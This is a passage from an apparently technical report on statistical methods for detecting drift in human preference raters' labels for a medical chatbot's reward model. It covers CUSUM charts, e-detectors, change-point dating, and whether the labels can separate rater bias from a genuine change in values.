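A small correlation has a large effect in a big batch. Suppose raters judge 100 pairs a day, each with a predicted agreement of 0.80, and ρ is 0.05. The term in square brackets is 5.95, so the standard deviation of the daily agreement rate rises from 0.04 to about 0.10. A day with only 70 agreements is then not unusual. It would add 2.8 to a binomial CUSUM, almost halfway to a threshold of 6, but only about 0.5 to a beta-binomial CUSUM.

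Survey researchers call the same term, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the design effect. Dividing the number of labels by it gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative. Suppose 1,000 labels come from 50 shifts of 20 raters, each of whom supplies one label, and ρ within a shift is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, so the 1,000 labels are as informative as about 513 independent ones. The standard error of the overall rate is about 40% larger than the company would calculate if it ignored the correlation.

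Correlation makes labels much less informative when groups are larger. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with groups of 200 raters and a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, in which 1,000 labels are only as informative as about 48 independent ones. One group's labels can't be more informative than 1/ρ independent labels, or 20 when ρ is 0.05, however many it supplies. A company with a fixed budget therefore learns more by spreading labels over many shifts and vendors than by buying more from the same group.

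Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. A company can estimate it from the extra scatter between shifts in its baseline period. The beta-binomial is harder to use for live comparisons, because Höhle's version has one predicted rate for each batch and a day's comparisons have many. It is easier to keep the score for each comparison and set the threshold by replaying the baseline data in random order. The company should shuffle whole shifts, not single labels, to preserve the correlation.

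### Separate charts for topics, raters and guidelines

Even a well-made chart of all live labels gives little information about what caused an alarm. Separate charts for each topic, group of raters and version of the guidelines can narrow down the cause, provided the company stores those details with every label. For example, a shift confined to emotional topics would fit the strain hypothesis, while a shift confined to one vendor's raters would be a reason to check that vendor's training or working conditions.

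Suppose the medical company's reward model predicts that raters will choose the cautious answer 66% of the time on the latest mix of questions, but they choose it only 60%. The changed mix then accounts for four points of the fall from 70%, and the other six points are unexplained. That month the company had both original and newly hired raters, and it had given rewritten guidelines to half of each group.

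| Raters | Guidelines | Labels | Predicted votes for caution | Actual votes for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Old | 250 | 66% | 66% |
| Original | New | 250 | 66% | 54% |
| New | Old | 250 | 66% | 67% |
| New | New | 250 | 66% | 53% |

Charts for the two groups of raters would both show a fall of six points, so hiring is an unlikely cause. Charts for the two sets of guidelines would show almost no change under the old wording and a fall of more than twelve points under the new one. This suggests that the new wording caused the fall, though whether the new labels are better or worse depends on why the company rewrote the guidelines.

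The comparison works only because some raters in each group used each version. If the company had given the new guidelines only to new raters, the two explanations would predict the same results. A company can avoid this problem by introducing new guidelines in stages to randomly chosen raters.

The company could instead add the rater's group to the baseline model. In the earlier turnover example, a baseline with separate predictions for hospital workers and for everyone else would stay accurate as the hospital workers left, so the chart would not raise an alarm. This would help the company detect changes in individual judgment, but it would need another chart to detect the turnover. More generally, the chart can't detect any change that the baseline already predicts. To monitor the ages of chickenpox patients, Höhle used a baseline with a steady trend over time. If a baseline for preference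 labels included such a trend, it could predict that a slow drift would continue, and the chart would then miss the drift.

Like charts for individual raters, these separate charts are slower to detect a change that affects everyone, and they add false alarms. If the company splits the labels by topic, by group and by guideline version, and also keeps the overall chart, it uses every label four times and gets up to about four times as many false alarms. It could check the separate charts only after the overall chart raises an alarm, but it would then miss changes that cancel out, such as more caution about chest pain and less about colds.

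The way a company assigns work can distort the comparison too. In the surgical data, a senior surgeon took over when a trainee's operation ran into serious trouble, and the hospital recorded the case under the senior surgeon's name. This made trainees' results look better than their skill warranted, and the risk score could not correct for it because the trouble began after the score was calculated. If raters can skip difficult pairs or pass them to a colleague, the same thing will happen to their charts, so the company should record who first received each pair as well as who judged it.

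## How soon can a shift be found, and how sure can one be?

A CUSUM that scores each anchor comparison takes about 180 comparisons to detect a fall in agreement from 80% to 70%, and it raises a false alarm about once every 15,400 comparisons. Statisticians have worked out how fast any formula could be at a given false-alarm rate, and the CUSUM is close to that limit. A company could detect the fall much sooner only by getting better data or accepting more false alarms.

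### The limit on speed

Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, set out the classic result. As the average run length grows, the shortest achievable delay approaches

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / information per observation

The information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how easy it is to tell two probability distributions apart. The calculation divides each possible result's probability after the change by its probability before, then averages the logarithms of these ratios, weighting each by the result's probability after the change. For a fall in agreement from 0.80 to 0.70, the information is about 0.028 per comparison, the same as the CUSUM's average step after the fall.

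A single comparison provides very little evidence. It typically multiplies the odds of a drop in agreement by about 1.03, so reaching odds of 15,000 to one takes about 340 comparisons.

The formula therefore gives a delay of about 340 comparisons for an average run length of 15,000, but the CUSUM takes only 180. The formula becomes accurate only for extremely long run lengths. A CUSUM's average run length is roughly a constant times exp(h), where h is the threshold, and the formula leaves out the constant, which is about 38 here. The formula is still a good guide to how the delay grows. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about ln(10)/0.028, or 82, comparisons to the company's wait.

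| Agreement after a fall from 0.80 | Information per comparison | Extra comparisons if false alarms are to be ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.0048 | 482 |
| 0.75 | 0.0074 | 312 |
| 0.70 | 0.028 | 82 |
| 0.60 | 0.105 | 22 |

A fall of five points takes about four times as many comparisons to detect reliably as a fall of ten, because each comparison carries only about a quarter as much information.

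Moustakides proved in 1986 that, for any average run length, no detector with that run length has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM, provided that observations are independent and the rates before and after the change are known. The 180 comparisons are therefore close to the minimum for this false alarm rate. A company that wants to detect the fall sooner has to collect more comparisons a day, choose more informative ones, or accept more false alarms.

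### Betting against "no change"

Raters' judgments are seldom independent, and the company never knows the rates exactly. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) developed a type of chart whose false alarm guarantee doesn't require independent judgments or exactly known rates.

An e-detector works like a running bet that something has changed. Before each comparison, an imaginary gambler adds one new unit to the pot and bets all of it that agreement has fallen to 70%. A disagreement multiplies the pot by 0.30/0.20, or 1.5, and an agreement multiplies it by 0.70/0.80, or 0.875:

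new pot = multiplier × (old pot + 1)

If the first three results are a disagreement, an agreement and a disagreement, the pot grows from 0 to 1.5, then 2.19, then 4.78. While raters still disagree 20% of the time, the bet is fair, because 0.20 × 1.5 + 0.80 × 0.875 = 1, so the pot holds, on average, no more than the gambler has put in. Once agreement falls to 70%, the pot tends to grow exponentially.

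Formally, a quantity M that starts at zero and never goes negative is an e-detector if, as long as nothing has changed,

E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

Here E means the expected value, and τ is the time at which the gambler stops. The inequality has to hold for every stopping rule that uses only the results so far.

If the company raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, then M is at least 1/α at the alarm, so by the inequality the expected time to the alarm is also at least 1/α. The company can therefore guarantee an average of at least 15,000 comparisons between false alarms by setting the threshold at 15,000, without running any simulations.

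This argument requires only that each bet is fair or unfavourable to the gambler, given all the earlier results, so the results need not be independent. In the example, the chance of a disagreement must never exceed 20% while things are normal. If tired raters disagree 22% of the time on some afternoons, the gambler has an edge on those afternoons, and the guarantee no longer holds, even if the overall average is 20%.

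### What the guarantee costs

The added delay depends on which version the company uses. One version resembles a CUSUM and uses only the most successful of the gambler's bets instead of their sum. Its threshold of 15,000 corresponds to 9.6 on the CUSUM's logarithmic scale, up from 6, and the delay rises from about 180 comparisons to about 300. If the judgments are in fact independent, most of this extra caution is unnecessary, because false alarms would come only about every 580,000 comparisons.

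The version that adds up all the bets is called the Shiryaev-Roberts form. The sum is never smaller than its largest term, so it reaches the threshold at least as early as the largest term does. Shin and colleagues recommend this form for companies that can't model their normal data well enough to calculate a lower threshold. By a standard approximation, its delay is about 200 comparisons in this example, so the guarantee adds about 20 comparisons instead of 120. Shin and colleagues prove a looser upper limit on the average delay, about 420 comparisons for either version.

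The company also doesn't know how far agreement will fall. It can run several e-detectors, each designed for a different size of fall, and average their totals, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. With three e-detectors, the one best suited to the actual fall may have to reach three times the threshold before the average reaches it. For a fall to 70%, that adds at most about 39 comparisons (ln(3)/0.028).

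### When the normal level is uncertain

Work published in 2026 strengthens the guarantee and extends it to cases where the company knows less about its baseline.

A rule can have a long average run length and still raise many early false alarms. For example, a rule that raises an alarm on the first comparison half the time, and otherwise waits for 30,000, has an average run length of about 15,000. Milder versions of this problem occur in practice because some charts start partway to the threshold to catch early faults. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that e-detectors also limit early false alarms. With a threshold of b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t comparisons is at most t/b. At a threshold of 15,000, that chance is at most 10% over the first 1,500 comparisons, or 15 working days at 100 a day. *A complete characterization of sequential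 testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) adds similar limits to the average run length for the same reason.

A company may only be able to give a range of normal agreement rates. Suppose it accepts any rate of 78% or more, which would cover the tired afternoons. Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* that the delay then depends on whichever normal level is hardest to tell apart from the new one. Here that level is 78%, and the information per comparison falls from 0.028 to 0.017, so making false alarms ten times rarer takes about 133 extra comparisons instead of 82. Their proof assumes independent data. They also construct a detector that achieves the best possible growth rate for any measurement with fixed limits, including yes-or-no labels.

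The hardest case is when a company has no trustworthy baseline. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, run a separate set of bets against every possible constant level and raise an alarm only when every set has won enough to reach the threshold. In one simulation, the rate of some outcome rose from 30% to 50% after about 3,500 observations, and the threshold guaranteed an average of at least 100,000 observations between false alarms. The median delay was 314 observations, compared with 132 from the simple formula for a known starting level. Part of the gap comes from having to learn the old level from limited data, since a prediction that allows for this gives 245. The version they simulated was also deliberately conservative.

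If the change comes too early, no method of this kind can reliably detect it. Suppose agreement falls from 80% to 70% after 100 comparisons and stays there. The only evidence against a constant level of 70% comes from those first 100 comparisons, and on average it amounts to odds of about 13 to one. Reaching 15,000 to one would take about 370 comparisons at the old level, however long the company monitors afterwards. The paper's main results assume independent data, though an appendix covers a simple case in which each result depends on the one before.

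### Dating a change afterwards

After an alarm, the company needs to know when the shift began so that it can decide which labels to review. The last time the CUSUM was at zero gives a rough date, and looking back over the whole record can give a better one.

In the simplest case, agreement fell once, and the company picks the date that makes the record most probable. If agreement fell from 80% to 70%, a standard approximation gives an average error in that date of about 55 comparisons, or half a day's anchors. If it fell only to 76%, the error is about 320 comparisons, or three days' anchors. More months of data at either end hardly help, because only the comparisons close to the change help to date it.

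Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, deal with the harder case of many items whose Bradley-Terry scores may change several times. Their method divides the record into segments, finds the best-fitting scores within each, and measures how improbable the actual choices are under those scores. It adds a fixed penalty for every segment, because otherwise the best fit would always have as many segments as possible. It then finds the division with the lowest total, and a second pass adjusts each estimated change date using only the data around it.

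The method provably finds the right number of changes, at nearly the right dates, if the signal is strong enough. The signal is the number of comparisons between changes multiplied by the square of the jump in scores, so a jump half as large needs four times as many comparisons. When any item can be compared with any other, the required signal also grows with the square of the number of items. It is higher still when there are more changes or when some items nearly always beat others.

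In simulations with 10 to 100 items and 500 to 2,000 comparisons between changes, the method found the right number of changes in every trial. Its estimates of when the changes happened were off by 9 to 13 comparisons on average. However, the simulated changes were drastic, such as reversing the whole ranking. It would be much harder to date a gradual change, such as raters slowly losing patience with cautious answers.

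The method also assumes that the same items compete repeatedly, as sports teams do. Most chatbot answers appear in only a few comparisons, so the company can't track their scores over time. It could instead treat a few unchanging models as the items, much as Chatbot Arena does.

### Which preference changed?

Han and Lee (2024), in *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, build each item's score from its measured features:

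score = part specific to the item + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The method fits new weights in each segment. For example, the weight on caution might drop from 0.85 to 0.41 while the weight on length stayed the same. The company would then have a date for the shift and a reason to look at caution first.

Han and Lee choose the segments using the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data. Extra segments shorten the description of the choices but lengthen the description of the model, so the company doesn't have to choose a penalty for extra segments. In Han and Lee's simulations, this method found the right number of changes in 96% to 100% of trials. The method of Li and colleagues did so in 60% to 95% of trials on the same data, despite a perfect record in Li and colleagues' own tests. Han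 and Lee suggest that the older method depends on settings that are hard to choose well when data are limited. In half of the comparisons, it also lacked the features that helped to generate the results.

Both papers applied their methods to professional basketball games from 1980 to 2016. Li and colleagues found seven changes and Han and Lee found nine, with only five dates in common. Each paper matches its dates to famous events, such as Michael Jordan's first retirement, but basketball has enough famous events to make almost any date look plausible. A company should check whether a different method also finds a date before it discards any labels.

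Nobody has yet shown that the feature weights can identify what changed. Han and Lee's simulations tested how well the method finds the number and dates of the changes, and their basketball results list only the teams' overall scores. The weights would be especially unreliable if cautious answers also tended to be long, because the method could then raise one weight and lower the other without fitting the data any worse. Neither paper tested its method on preference labels.

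### Gradual drift

Most of these results assume a sudden change. If raters slowly lost patience with warnings, their ratings would shift gradually, and the early data would contain very little evidence of the shift.

Suppose agreement falls steadily from 80% to 70% over 125 working days, or about six months, with 100 anchor comparisons a day. The daily CUSUM designed to detect a fall of one standard deviation does not count shortfalls of less than two percentage points. Without random variation, its sum would stay at zero for the first 25 days and pass the threshold of 5 on day 47, when agreement would be about 76%. Random variation usually makes the alarm come somewhat earlier. The same chart would detect a sudden fall to 70% in about three days.

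The company can make this problem worse by updating its baseline too often. Agreement falls by only 1.7 points in a month of 21 working days. The daily CUSUM takes about 38 days to detect a fall of two points, so if the company re-estimated its baseline every month, it would usually do so before the alarm came.

E-detectors can tolerate some drift, because their guarantee holds even if the normal level varies within a set range. If the company accepts any level above 78%, the guarantee still holds during a slow slide to 79%. But the first 25 days of the slide would count as normal, so the company has to decide in advance how much drift to accept.

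The methods for dating changes assume that scores stay constant between changes. If scores rise or fall steadily instead, these methods tend to fit a series of steps whose dates match no actual event. Several small steps in the same direction suggest that the company should fit a smooth trend instead.

### Hundreds of raters at once

A company that charts every rater separately will get frequent false alarms, even if each chart rarely produces one. Suppose 300 raters each judge five anchor items a day, and each rater's CUSUM chart gives a false alarm about once every 15,000 comparisons. Each chart would then give one false alarm in 3,000 working days, or about 12 years. But the raters make 1,500 comparisons a day between them, so the company would get a false alarm about every ten working days, or 25 a year.

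Whether the company should believe an alarm depends on how often raters really change. If ten raters a year fall to 70% agreement and the charts eventually detect them all, the company sees about 35 alarms a year, ten of them real. It should therefore give a flagged rater a fresh set of anchor items before retraining or dismissing them.

Alternatively, it can raise the thresholds. To cut 25 false alarms a year to one, each chart's false alarms must become 25 times rarer, which adds about 114 comparisons (ln(25)/0.028) to the delay. About ten in every 11 alarms would then be real. But the average time to detect a fall in one rater would rise from 36 working days to 59, and that rater would keep supplying labels for the extra month.

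Averaging can help when several raters change together. The company gives each of the 300 raters an e-detector, updates them all after every round of one comparison per rater, and charts the average of their totals. This average is also an e-detector, as long as each bet stays fair given everyone's earlier results. A year of 250 working days has 1,250 rounds, so a threshold of 1,250 allows at most about one false alarm a year. If only one rater changes, that rater's total has to reach nearly 375,000 to bring the average to the threshold, which takes about as long as reaching the stricter threshold on a separate chart. If 30 raters change at once, for example because they share a supervisor, their totals need to average only about 12,500, so the alarm comes much sooner.

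## Can the labels alone show whether values have changed?

With a good chart and enough labels, the company with the medical chatbot can tell that its raters choose the cautious answer less often than they used to, and roughly when the decline began. It may also be able to rule out chance, a mix shift and turnover. That leaves rater drift and target change, and more labels of the same kind can't separate them.

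Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of a choice equal the gap between the two answers' scores. That gap can be written as a sum:

log-odds of choosing the cautious answer = value term + bias term

The value term is the gap that would result if raters judged exactly by the target values, with full attention and all the relevant facts. The bias term covers everything else that affects their choices, such as irritation with warnings or a misread guideline. A change in the target values changes the value term, while rater drift changes the bias term.

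In the example, the log-odds fall from 0.85 to 0.41. The table gives two histories that would produce a steady fall.

| | First month | Two months later | Four months later | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values change: value term | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Values change: bias term | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raters drift: value term | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Raters drift: bias term | 0 | −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.44 |
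| Votes for caution in either history | 70% | 67% | 63% | 60% |

Both histories give every choice the same probability in every month, so any set of labels is equally likely under either. If the company thought the histories equally plausible at the start, it should still think so after a million labels.

Other histories also fit the labels. The value term may have been 0.41 all along, while the raters began with a bias of 0.44 toward caution and lost it with practice. In that case, the values would not have changed, but the newer labels would be better.

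Inattention adds another unknown. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds as

log-odds = default + attention × value gap

The default covers habits such as favouring the answer shown first. Attention multiplies the value gap because a rater who skims notices less of the difference between the answers. Xing proves that any combination of proposed values and attention levels will fit the observed choices exactly if the defaults can be adjusted freely. With no default and a constant value gap of 0.85, a drop in attention from 1 to 0.48 produces the 60%. An even split can therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better but raters seldom notice why.

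The labels can sometimes show that no single set of scores explains them. If one did, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons (A over B, B over C, C over A) would add up to zero. Xing tested this on 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 models and found larger departures from zero than chance would readily produce (p = 0.008). Pooling votes from different people on different prompts could also cause such departures. The test also misses some biases, such as a steady preference for concise answers, which acts just like a score and so keeps the sum at zero.

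### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an AI system could work out what a person wants by watching what the person does. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's reasoning, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

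Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because for any behaviour there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. A rater who always picks the cautious answer may want caution and pursue it competently, want boldness and get it wrong every time, or want nothing and choose out of habit. More observation would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

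Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would output the planner and the reward function. They show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else
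- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function reversed

Armstrong has explained in a talk that, on the second account, every decision a person makes is the best one available. Describing each of these pairs takes little more than describing the behaviour itself. Any other pair that fits the behaviour must also contain enough information to generate it, so its description can't be much shorter.

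Every sensible pair of planner and wants has a counterpart in which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and the planner works against those wants. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and they add almost nothing to the program's length. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

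This part of the argument is open to challenge, because a complicated account of human motives could still be the shortest way to generate behaviour as complicated as ours, just as a long list of physical laws might be the shortest way to generate everything that happens. The sensible pair might then be among the simplest. But its mirror image would be about equally simple, so the observer would still need some other reason to choose between them.

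The paper calls such reasons normative assumptions. They are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody can derive them from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about one another's motives.

### From one period to a change over time

The theorem concerns a fixed pattern of behaviour, so applying it to a change in raters' preferences requires a short inference. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a situation can include everything that has happened before, so it can include the date. A rater's choices over six months then count as one pattern of behaviour. Any sequence of reward functions fits that pattern, including one in which the rewards never change.

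Preferring simpler histories helps a little more here, because it gives us a reason to doubt one in which the value term fell by 3 and the bias term rose by 2.56. Those two large changes would have to cancel almost exactly. But it doesn't help us choose between the two histories in the table above, since each contains one steady change of the same size.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model users who learn by trial and error which of several options succeeds most often. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but a biased user overlooks one success in five. That user sees it succeed 40% of the time, just as an unbiased user would if the option really succeeded 40% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users' sequences of choices follow the same probabilities, however long an observer watches, if the users start with the same beliefs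 and decide in the same way. In simulations, programs trained to tell such users apart did no better than guessing.

In this model, the bias can't be distinguished from a difference in the world, but the company has to distinguish bias from a difference in values. The proof also covers only a fixed bias. It remains an open question whether actions alone could reveal confirmation bias, which depends on what the user already believes.

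### Explaining behaviour without changed tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) propose always resolving the ambiguity in the same direction, by treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes.

Stigler and Becker define prices broadly enough to include time. People who listen to a lot of good music tend to want more of it, and Stigler and Becker explain this without a change in taste. They suppose that people want musical appreciation, which listeners produce from time and skill. Listening builds this skill, which Stigler and Becker call consumption capital. If a novice needs two hours to get as much appreciation as an experienced listener gets in one, experience has halved the price of appreciation. The listener consumes more because the price has fallen, while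 their tastes stay the same.

A similar explanation could apply to the medical chatbot. If the company pays per comparison and raises its quotas, raters lose more earnings when they read a long, careful answer. They may then favour shorter, bolder answers without having changed their minds about caution. The company can test this by paying raters by the hour. If the explanation is right, the cautious votes should recover.

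Stigler and Becker object that changed tastes can explain any behaviour, while explanations based on prices have to obey the rest of economic theory. They admit that their thesis can't be proved directly, but defend it as the more productive way to do research. The thesis's flexibility is also a weakness, because an economist can always suppose that some unmeasured skill or cost has changed.

The proposal gives a company good reason to look first for changes in raters' incentives and working conditions. But it would fail as a rule for choosing training data whenever the values the AI should be trained on really had changed. Even if raters' tastes are stable, their old labels aren't necessarily better. An experienced rater may notice that many warnings are padding, just as an experienced listener may hear more in the music than a novice.

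### Assumptions that would separate the two terms

A company can learn more from the labels if it makes an assumption about the bias, the simplest being that some items are free of it. If the company thinks raters have lost patience with long answers, it can look at pairs in which both answers are equally short. Under this assumption, a fall of 0.44 on those pairs would reflect a change in values.

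This works only if the company has identified the right bias. Raters who had started to read "helpful" as "reassuring" would also favour the bolder answer in short pairs. Repeating the items would not reveal a consistent misreading, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking raters how they interpret the criteria, or testing whether different groups respond differently to the same items.

The company could instead assume that the bias is the same on every topic. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the cautious answer fall by 0.20 on most topics and by 0.90 on back pain. A shared bias can't explain the difference, so the value term must have fallen by 0.70 more on back pain than on those topics. The company still doesn't know how much of the 0.20 is bias unless it also knows that values stayed the same on at least one topic. But many biases vary by topic. Strain, if it exists, should mainly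 affect emotional questions. The assumption also hides any change in values that applies to every topic, such as a decision to make the chatbot less wary in general.

The speed of a change in the labels does not show whether values have changed. A sudden fall in ratings is often bias when a vendor has replaced its instructions overnight, but not when a regulator has withdrawn a drug and the correct advice has changed the same day. Slow changes are no easier to classify, because raters can lose patience over months.

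A company might also assume only that the bias is small. If the bias term stays between −c and c, the value term fell by between 0.44 − 2c and 0.44 + 2c. So if c is below 0.22, values must have shifted away from caution. A bias of 0.22 would move an evenly matched pair from 50% to about 55%. The limit is hard to justify because nobody has measured most of these biases in preference raters.

More ambitious methods specify how the bias works and correct for it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) models bias as varying with the context and the responses, whereas earlier methods often assumed a single level of rationality. Such a model can improve the estimated rewards if it describes the bias correctly, but otherwise the correction removes some of the values and leaves some of the bias.

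When the assumptions still allow a range of possible values, the company can plan for all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option that performs best under the least favourable reward function that fits the feedback. This limits the damage from a wrong guess, but the company still won't know whether its raters' values changed.

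### What other data can add

Response times can distinguish a weaker preference from haste. Psychologists often describe a choice with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up gradually and unevenly until it reaches a boundary. Let v be the average speed at which evidence builds up for the favoured answer, and b the distance to the boundary. A strong preference makes v large, and a careful rater has a large b. The log-odds of choosing the favoured answer are 2bv, so the choices reveal only the product of the two. The average decision time depends on them differently:

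average time = (b / v) × (2P − 1)

where P is the probability of choosing the favoured answer. If raters took 60 seconds on average in the first month, the two explanations predict very different times six months later.

| | First month | Later, if the preference weakened | Later, if raters became hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for caution | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Average decision time | 60 seconds | 63 seconds | 14 seconds |

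*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and response times together can identify the average preference in a group, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. Choices alone can't do this when raters differ. The main proof assumes all raters have the same boundary, which is unlikely if some are careful and others rushed. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that the boundary depends on the task as well as the person, so changing the prompts could move it too. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), inferring preferences from response times also requires assumptions about the noise in people's choices.

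Some direct evidence suggests that response times contain information missing from choices. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgments by 25 people about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The choices revealed almost nothing about how much closer one bar was, but average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Standard preference datasets don't include response times, though they would be easy to record.

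Even perfect timing data would not separate values from every kind of bias. A rater who is irritated by warnings really does have a weaker preference for the cautious answer, so the irritation affects v just as a new medical opinion would.

Asking raters the same question twice, or letting them decline to choose, can help show whether they hold a firm opinion. Neither shows whether that opinion reflects the target values, since a bias can be just as stable. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that a 60% vote for the cautious answer can come from raters who each choose it with a probability of 60%, or from a firm 60% majority and a firm 40% minority. Two raters disagree 48% of the time in either case, but raters who answer twice contradict themselves 48% of the time in the first case and never in the second. Letting raters decline identifies those who have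 no preference and would otherwise pick an answer only because they must.

Asking raters for their reasons is a more direct way to find out whether values have changed. Keswani and colleagues call for this kind of data because they could not determine from repeated choices why people in their kidney study had changed. If a rater cites new research on needless referrals, the company can check that research. But people often misjudge their own motives. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values vary with the order of the questions. They also describe an experiment in which some participants changed their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one.

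Changing what people experience can also help, if values and bias would react differently to the change. In simulations by Biechy and colleagues, an observer made one option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users abandoned it while those with confirmation bias kept choosing it, and 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate the two groups almost completely. The test cannot detect a fixed tendency to overlook successes, because users with that bias see a forced failure the same way unbiased users do. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures too disruptive for real users and say fabricating outcomes should be prohibited.

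Finally, the company may know of an event that could have caused the shift, such as a new guideline or a published study. A well-designed comparison can measure how much of the fall it caused, if nothing else changed at the same time. But suppose raters choose fewer cautious answers because they read a study reporting that needless referrals lead patients to ignore urgent ones. The company then knows why the labels changed, but still has to decide whether the study is a good reason to change what the chatbot should do.

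## Which comparisons can separate rater drift from a change in values?

To separate rater drift from target change, the company with the medical chatbot has to collect a different kind of label, because more of the same kind can't distinguish the two. The company can keep the items, the people or the working conditions the same and check whether the labels still change. Each of these comparisons can rule out some explanations for the fall from 70% to 60%, though none measures values directly.

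### Rating old items again

The company can give today's raters a sample of the comparisons that raters judged in the first month. If the results differ, a change in the mix of comparisons isn't the reason, because the items are the same. Testing organisations use a similar method, called trend scoring, when they reuse an essay question. Their current scorers mark a sample of essays from the earlier exam, and the organisation compares the new scores with the old ones.

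The result can depend heavily on which essays go into the sample. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) gives an example in which scorers mark each essay 0 or 1, and 80% of essays get a 1. When a second scorer from the same team marks the essays, 90% of the 1s stay at 1 and 40% of the 0s rise to 1.

Suppose the scorers at the next exam either judge exactly as the first team did or have become stricter. If they are stricter, only 80% of the 1s stay at 1 and 20% of the 0s rise. The table shows how many 1s they would give to 100 old essays in each case.

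| Sample of old essays | 1s from the first scorers | 1s from unchanged scorers | 1s from stricter scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix of scores as the exam | 80 | 80 | 68 |
| Equal numbers of 0s and 1s | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| Nine 1s for every 0 | 90 | 85 | 74 |

With equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the scorers who haven't changed seem to have become more lenient, and those who became stricter seem unchanged. Testing programmes still have a good reason to use samples whose mix of scores differs from the exam's, because a sample with the same mix may contain very few essays with a rare score.

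In *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) showed by direct calculation that this problem affects two standard measures, the share of essays that get the same score twice and the t-test on average scores. McClellan and colleagues also found it in Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance.

To correct for this, the organisation compares essays that started with the same score. For essays that first got a 0, it compares today's scores with the second scores that the original team gave to such essays. It does the same for essays that first got a 1, then combines the results. In the example, unchanged scorers would match the original 40% and 90% regardless of the sample, while stricter scorers would fall below both.

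*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) tested this remedy in simulations, with 1,000 runs for each of 78,750 combinations of sample size, sampling plan and scoring behaviour. The usual tests kept false alarms under control only when the sample had the same mix of scores as the exam. Six versions of the corrected test raised false alarms about 1% to 2% of the time under every sampling plan and detected changes 75% to 79% of the time on average.

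That average depends on which changes the researchers chose to simulate. Detection was almost certain in at least half of the conditions with a real change. It was poor when scorers were equally severe overall and differed only in how sharply they separated good essays from weak ones. In other simulations, Park's *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* found that changes in severity had little effect on how accurately a test classified students, while changes in scorers' ability to discriminate had a larger effect. Poor detection of changes in discrimination would also be a drawback with preference labels, where severity matters little.

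A company that re-rates old comparisons can make the same sampling mistake. Suppose every pair has a 70% chance of a cautious vote, and the company re-rates only the pairs that got a cautious vote in the first month. About 30% of those labels will switch to the bolder answer, even though no rater's preferences have changed. Re-rating a random sample of old pairs avoids this. The corrected test also needs some pairs that two raters judged in the baseline period, and companies that pay for one label per comparison won't have them.

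Drift in exam scoring can be small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes how the scoring company's own researchers compared scorers' marks with experts' marks on the same responses over three years. Scorers became slightly stricter on some tasks and more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' results was less than one point, on scales spanning 432 to 582 points.

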